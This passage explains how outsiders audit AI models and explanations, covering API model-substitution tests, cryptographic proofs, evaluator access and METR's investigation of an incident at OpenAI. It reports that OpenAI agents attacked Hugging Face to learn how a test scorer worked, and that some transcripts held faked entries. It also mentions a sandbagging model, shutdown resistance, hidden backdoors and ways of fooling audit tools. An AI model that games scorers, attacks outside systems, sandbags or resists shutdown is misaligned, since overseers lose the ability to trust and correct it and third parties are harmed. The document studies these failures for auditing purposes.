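Explanations can make an audit much easier if the provider is honest. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) considers an auditor who wants to know whether a particular feature, such as sex, ever changes a model's verdict. The auditor knows the type of model, chooses the inputs, and receives a truthful verdict and explanation for each one.

With a linear model, one counterfactual explanation is enough to show an auditor whether the model uses a given feature. Suppose the model approves an applicant when 3 × income + 2 × savings + 0 × age exceeds some threshold, with each feature on a suitable scale. The smallest change that turns a refusal into an approval is in proportion to the weights, so income rises by three units for every two units of savings, and age stays the same. The auditor can tell from this that age has no weight, because otherwise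 the smallest change would include a change in age.

For decision trees, each explanation lists the tests that led to the verdict. The researchers trained a tree on US census data to predict income, and their auditor needed 11 queries on average to discover that the tree used sex, compared with 248 when testing random pairs of inputs. With a deeper tree trained on credit data, the figures were 54 and 905. Another kind of explanation, Anchors, may reveal nothing beyond the verdicts in the worst case, even when the explanations are truthful.

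These results differ from those of Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg mainly in assuming that the provider is honest, although the auditor in *XAudit* can also choose the inputs. If the provider might lie, checking its explanations can take more work than auditing the model without them. Verifying an Anchors explanation's claimed accuracy to within one percentage point takes on the order of 10,000 samples, while finding a feature that changes the verdict in 1% of random pairs takes on the order of 100 pairs and no explanations. Yadav and colleagues say that no auditor could detect from the answers alone that a provider was answering every query with a model other than the one it uses, and they suggest having a trusted third party hold the model.

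### Models that recognise artificial inputs

An auditor who distrusts the provider's explanations could run LIME or SHAP on the model instead, but Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a dishonest provider can fool these methods too. Both test the model on altered copies of an input, many of which look unlike real data, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The provider can train a detector to recognise such copies, then use a harmless model to answer them and a discriminatory model to judge real people, so the explanation will mostly describe the harmless model.

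Auditors can make their tests harder to detect by ensuring that every altered application could have come from a real person. This is easier with carefully written pairs of CVs than with sentences deleted at random. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) similarly recommends that tests of a model's identity use prompts that look like ordinary traffic, so that a provider can't spot them and send them to a different model.

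### Whether an API serves the model it names

An explanation of one model is of little use if another model makes the decisions. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this that needs only text:

1. Choose 20 to 25 prompts.
2. Collect about ten replies to each from the API, and as many from a trusted copy of the model.
3. Score the similarity of two replies to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character.
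4. Add the average similarity between two API replies to the average between two trusted replies, then subtract twice the average between one of each.
5. Shuffle the replies between the two groups many times, and see how often chance alone gives a result as large.

If replies from the same source match in 12 positions on average and replies from different sources match in 9, step 4 gives 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If both sources serve the same model, the result should be close to zero.

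The researchers tried the test on models they had altered by storing the weights less precisely or adding a hidden statistical mark to the text. It detected the changes 77.4% of the time in the median case. In summer 2024, they applied it to 31 commercial endpoints (addresses through which customers can query a model) that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven served something measurably different from the weights Meta had released. One company's version of a small Llama model was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The researchers disclose that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

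A failed test does not show that the provider has swapped the model, because honest providers use different temperatures, penalties for repeated words and hidden instructions, all of which change the text. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for these differences. Its test measures how surprising each reply would be if it came from the claimed model, fits a single temperature to the whole batch, and counts the replies that are still very surprising. If a provider secretly sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model, those replies should stand out individually, whereas an honest change of settings affects the whole batch.

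With 200 requests, *API-TAIL* caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experimental settings, and wrongly flagged honest endpoints no more than 6.9% of the time. It failed completely in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. Two earlier tests, including an adapted version of the one by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, caught none of the 10% substitutions after the researchers adjusted them to tolerate the same honest differences.

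This method requires the weights of the claimed model, so outsiders can't use it to audit a closed one. They can instead compare a reseller with the provider's official API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 24 endpoints from three unofficial services that claimed to offer GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models. Eleven of the 24 failed a check that identifies models by their typical replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's API, but about 37% through the resellers. The researchers warn that a match with another model's replies supports the claim of a swap but does not prove it. The comparison also can't expose a provider that misdescribes its own model, because the provider supplies the reference.

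Customers can also compare a provider's current replies with its past ones to detect changes over time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) used the probabilities of one output token to detect changes as small as a single step of further training. For APIs that return only text, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for which two next tokens are tied as the most likely. Even a small change to the model can make one of them more likely than the other, so repeating these prompts can reveal the change using few tokens.

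An audit can detect that a model's behaviour has changed without identifying the cause. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), an audit flagged a different underlying model 78% of the time and a small change in temperature only 8% of the time, but it also flagged the same model 61% of the time when only the amount of reasoning had changed.

### Proofs that a committed model gave the explanation

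Statistical tests leave some uncertainty, and none of them can tell whether a lender used one model for its verdict and another for its explanation. Cryptography can rule this out if the lender cooperates. Le Merrer and Trédan suggested developing such protocols, and Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, built one for LIME. It combines a commitment, a published code that ties the lender to one set of weights without revealing them, with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. It works as follows:

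1. The lender publishes a commitment to its model's weights before any applications arrive.
2. An applicant submits her details and a random number, which the lender combines with a secret random number it has already committed to. Neither side can then control which altered copies LIME uses.
3. The lender returns a verdict, a LIME explanation and a proof that both came from the committed weights.
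4. The applicant's software checks the proof.

For small neural networks, generating a proof took up to about 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors, and checking it took at most 0.12 seconds. The networks had two layers of 16 units and up to 23 input features, so each had fewer than a thousand weights. The researchers also tested small random forests, which are collections of decision trees.

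Commercial language models have many billions of weights, and a proof takes more computation the larger the model is. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image model with 68 million weights. LIME needs a prediction for every altered copy, so proving an explanation with 300 copies, the number used in *ExpProof*, would take more than eight days at that rate. The 2022 figure is a poor guide to newer proof systems, but it shows why proving an explanation takes so much more computation than proving a single prediction.

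The proof would prevent the lender from inventing a separate model to explain each refusal, but it would not prevent the attack Slack and colleagues described. The lender could still commit to a model that contained the detector, the harmless part and the discriminatory part. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a lender can train a model to produce innocent explanations, and propose adding a proof of how the lender trained it. That proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor by tampering with those alone.

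Even when a lender is honest, its proof shows only that it ran LIME correctly. LIME can give two problems in an application the same scores whether either one alone would cause a rejection or only both together would. An applicant could therefore verify her explanation in a fraction of a second and still not know whether fixing one problem would be enough.

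## What access outside evaluators get to commercial models

A customer who checks a lender's proof sees only what the lender chooses to send. Specialist evaluators can negotiate for more access, and the European Commission can demand it. In 2024, Casper and colleagues made the best-known case that evaluators need more access. As far as the public knew then, outside audits of leading models had relied on queries and a few documents, such as short summaries of how a model was built.

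### The argument for deeper access

One objection to query-only audits is that a developer who knows which tests an auditor will run can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Queries also give little help with fixing flaws. If an auditor finds that a hiring tool penalises parental leave, the company can train it on corrected examples, but the tool may learn to handle those examples and remain biased in other cases.

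Gradients make the search for failures much more efficient. An auditor looking for a phrase that gets any CV an invitation could try phrases one at a time. With gradients, the auditor can calculate which changes of wording are likely to raise the probability of "invite". Such searches often find strings of gibberish that nobody would think to type. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients from open models. Outsiders can therefore get some of the benefit of gradients without having access to those of the closed model.

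Access to a model's weights also allows fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, often on a small set of examples. Researchers have almost entirely undone models' training to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning them on a few harmful examples. An auditor who can fine-tune a model can therefore find out what it could do if someone stole it or customers could retrain it. In the sandbagging game, further training exposed the model named Cedar.

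The argument is weaker for interpretability. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who suspects that a model panders to users' politics. If no classifier could predict from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, this would be better evidence against pandering than any number of conversations without pandering. But a capable language model will nearly always represent something a user has just told it, so auditors would usually find that the model represents the user's politics, which does not show that it panders.

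Information about a model's development also helps auditors. Developers may spend weeks or months finding settings that make fine-tuning work, and an auditor who has those settings can skip the search. An auditor who has the developer's internal test results can focus on what the developer did not test. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

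Casper and colleagues list which techniques each level of access allows:

| Access | Techniques it adds |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Standard test sets, hand-written attacks, attacks copied from another model, searches that don't use gradients |
| Grey-box, with token probabilities | Searches guided by the probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Searches guided by gradients, attacks that alter activations, mechanistic interpretability, fine-tuning |
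| White-box | Copying the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Reviews of methods, data and source code, and tests chosen to complement the developer's own |

According to this list, an auditor who can run any analysis on the provider's servers can use every technique that a copy of the weights would allow.

### Theft, cost and usefulness

Developers worry most that deeper access could leak the weights or trade secrets. A thief with the weights could run the model without the filters around it. Casper and colleagues propose research APIs, which let an auditor submit an analysis to run on the provider's servers. OpenAI already offered a limited version for GPT-3.5, which customers could fine-tune without receiving the weights. Another option is to give the auditor a mock model and mock data. The auditor develops tests on these, then submits the tests to run on the real model and data.

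It is hard to decide which results a research API can safely return. A small subset of the weights would reveal little, but the products of weights and activations might allow an auditor to reconstruct the model. Carlini and colleagues recovered part of a model's weights through an ordinary API. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure that lets developers object to particular requests and has somebody rule on the objections.

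Auditors can also work at the developer's premises, with full access to the model, without the weights leaving the building. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. Financial auditors work under confidentiality clauses and conflict-of-interest rules, and AI auditors could do the same. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to hire those employees.

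These measures reduce the risk of theft but add to the cost. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used roughly $400,000 of API credits in six days for its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a study of one incident at OpenAI. OpenAI supplied the credits, and its researchers had to answer questions and assemble data during an unusually busy period.

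In 2021, while lobbying the EU over its draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. The claim is reasonable for source code, because the code that runs a neural network contains little of what the network has learned. But the weights contain what it has learned, and an auditor who has them can still run every input-output test.

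Later experiments give Google's preference for testing more support than Casper and colleagues' paper would suggest. In *AuditBench*, the best queries uncovered more hidden behaviour than any tool that read activations, but many providers do not allow those queries. Evaluators may therefore gain more from fewer restrictions on querying than from access to the activations.

Neel Nanda, one of the researchers behind Google DeepMind's shutdown experiment, argued in 2025 that interpretability alone will not reliably reveal deception. The false alarms from the probes in the sandbagging game support his argument. Casper and colleagues do not propose relying on white-box methods alone, but these limits affect what an evaluator with limited bargaining power should ask for first. On the evidence so far, fine-tuning and unrestricted querying have a better record than reading activations.

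### What the European Commission can demand

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose models to investigate systemic risks, or to check that a provider is complying with the law when the information the office has gathered is insufficient. The office can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and providers that refuse can be fined.

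The article itself names only APIs and source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) goes much further. It came into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. On paper, the access it allows can include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability "to inspect and modify the system state" while the model is running, which appears to cover reading and changing activations. The Commission can also ask for access to everything the provider's employees can reach, which would normally include the raw reasoning text.

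Each request must suit the purpose of the evaluation and state the means of access and the deadline. The Commission can set a minimum connection speed, and the provider must not impose limits that materially impede the work. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of the Commission's access. This partly reduces the worry that developers will prepare for a test, because a provider that cannot see the queries will find it harder to train the model on them.

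The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. When it assesses their independence, it must consider any shared ownership or staff and any contracts with a provider in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert.

These powers belong to the Commission, so neither the rejected applicant nor the company that bought the hiring tool can use them. And an evaluation would examine the general-purpose model, but she may have been rejected because of the instructions the company added.

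### What companies have agreed to

Evaluators also get access by agreement with AI companies. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside their companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that each company provided access to its most capable internal models and to their raw chains of thought, which customers often cannot see.

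METR has also worked from documents. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines part of an Anthropic risk report, drawing on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. This outside-the-box access lets a reviewer check a company's reasoning about its model without running the model.

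Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the most serious risks arise while a company is using the model internally. The risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which tests of the model cannot reveal. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. It has been preparing to become such an evaluator, so it has an interest in this proposal, but its argument about timing does not depend on who does the evaluating.

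Anthropic promised access of this kind in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. Later that month, both companies signed a White House accord with other large AI developers. The signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This wording does not guarantee access to reasoning text, activations or weights, and a company could arguably satisfy it by hiring an auditor who only sends queries. The accord is voluntary, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see and publish.

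Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. The article does not mention activations or weights, so whether METR can examine them presumably depends on whether the risk assessors can.

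METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR can publicly say whether it thinks a removal was justified. The rule on architecture could affect published explanations of a model's behaviour, because describing which parts of a network produced a behaviour might reveal how the network is built.

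Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit, conducts narrower reviews for Anthropic and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them. Accenture, the first company Anthropic named as an embedded evaluator, also runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic pays it directly for the evaluation. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

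On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo, METR and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but says they get less than the employee-level access Altman had pledged. Goodfire specialises in interpreting models' internals, which suggests that at least one assessor gets some access to activations.

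### How METR inferred a motive

METR's investigation at OpenAI shows what an outsider can learn from reasoning text. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to use a specific flaw in a program to obtain a secret string, called a flag. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. OpenAI's early account, relayed in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, was that they were trying to steal the test's solutions.

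Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, plus more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers and could request more data. They could not query the research model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

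Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These analysis agents examined the transcripts of 100 agents that had joined the attack during the busiest hour for joining. They labelled every motive that each one expressed:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or direct access to it | 97 |
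| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two totals are too close to show which motive was more common. When the analysis agents had to choose one main motive, they chose the scorer for around 60% of the 100 and solutions or records for roughly 30%. METR warns that the two were often hard to separate, since an agent might want records of earlier attempts for reasons other than copying a solution.

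The agents' earlier discoveries provide better evidence. Before the attack, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, so they had little need to steal flags. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained as intended. Many were confident that their own task could not be solved as intended. They still lacked a way past the scorer. Some used the end of their own runs to send the others information about the scorer, when it was too late to use that information themselves.

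The agents wrongly believed that OpenAI had set up the transcript check. They could have succeeded by just submitting their flags. Their messages and chains of thought revealed this belief. Without them, someone who knew only what the agents did and how the scorer worked would have struggled to explain why the agents kept investigating the scorer.

METR also tested whether OpenAI had given it a representative record. It first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR took 15 messages about the attack from a random sample and could trace only three to the agents that wrote them. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. OpenAI then provided about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. METR traced 93 of 100 random messages to the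 action that produced them, and another six to a particular agent. It estimated that it now had a bit over 90% of the board's activity.

This makes it unlikely that a selective sample produced the result, but the labels could still be wrong, because METR had no time to check them carefully. METR also worried about the analysis agents, which made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts they read. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misrepresented some of the evidence.

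The record could also have been misleading. At least 96 transcripts contained faked entries, in which the command shown was not the one that ran, but all those METR found were small, obvious tests. METR searched for evidence that agents planned to manipulate their own chains of thought and found none. This gives some reason to trust the reasoning text, but such a search cannot detect a motive that an agent never wrote down.

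METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agreement with OpenAI excluded these questions. METR also had no access to the main model, so it could not check its explanation in the most direct way, by putting new agents in an isolated copy of the test and telling some of them that the scorer checks only the flag. If METR is right, those agents should lose most of their interest in the scorer. This experiment needs only black-box access, so in this respect METR had less access than an ordinary customer has to a commercial model.

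Readers of the report have less evidence than METR had. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 passages of raw reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. METR says the report notes any other removal by OpenAI that was important to its conclusions. It also acknowledges that trying not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some decisions about the text. A commenter on a forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US agency that investigates air accidents. METR still published more of the agents' reasoning than OpenAI did. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* complains that OpenAI's own report quotes essentially none.

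### The least access each claim needs

The examples in this table come from the hiring tool and from studies of actual models.

| Claim about a closed model | Least access that supports it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It sometimes behaves in a certain way | Black-box | The tool rejects a CV but invites the same applicant once she fills the gap |
| The behaviour is rare among inputs of a known kind | Black-box, plus a random sample of those inputs | No changed verdicts in 3,000 name swaps puts the rate below about 0.1% |
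| One suspected motive fits better than another | Black-box, with control over the instructions and the situation | Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting shutdown when its instructions clearly gave shutdown priority over the task |
| A fact shifts a decision without reversing it | Token probabilities, or a great many queries | Filling the gap lowers the probability of rejection from 99.9% to 99% |
| An agent expressed a certain aim while working | Raw reasoning text | OpenAI's agents wrote that they wanted information about the scorer |
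| It can do better than its test score suggests | Fine-tuning | Cedar's scores rose sharply after training on one correct answer |
| It used a certain intermediate step | Ability to change activations, if only through the provider's software | Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento" when researchers replaced Texas with California |
| A safeguard outside the model's weights altered the answer | Outside-the-box information, unless the response discloses it | A provider's records show that a filter sent a microbiologist's CV to another model |
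| Its training caused the behaviour | Outside-the-box information, including training data and records | The agreement with OpenAI excluded this question from METR's investigation |
| It never behaves in a certain way on any input | No level of access guarantees this for every model | Some backdoors escape any practical inspection, even with the weights |
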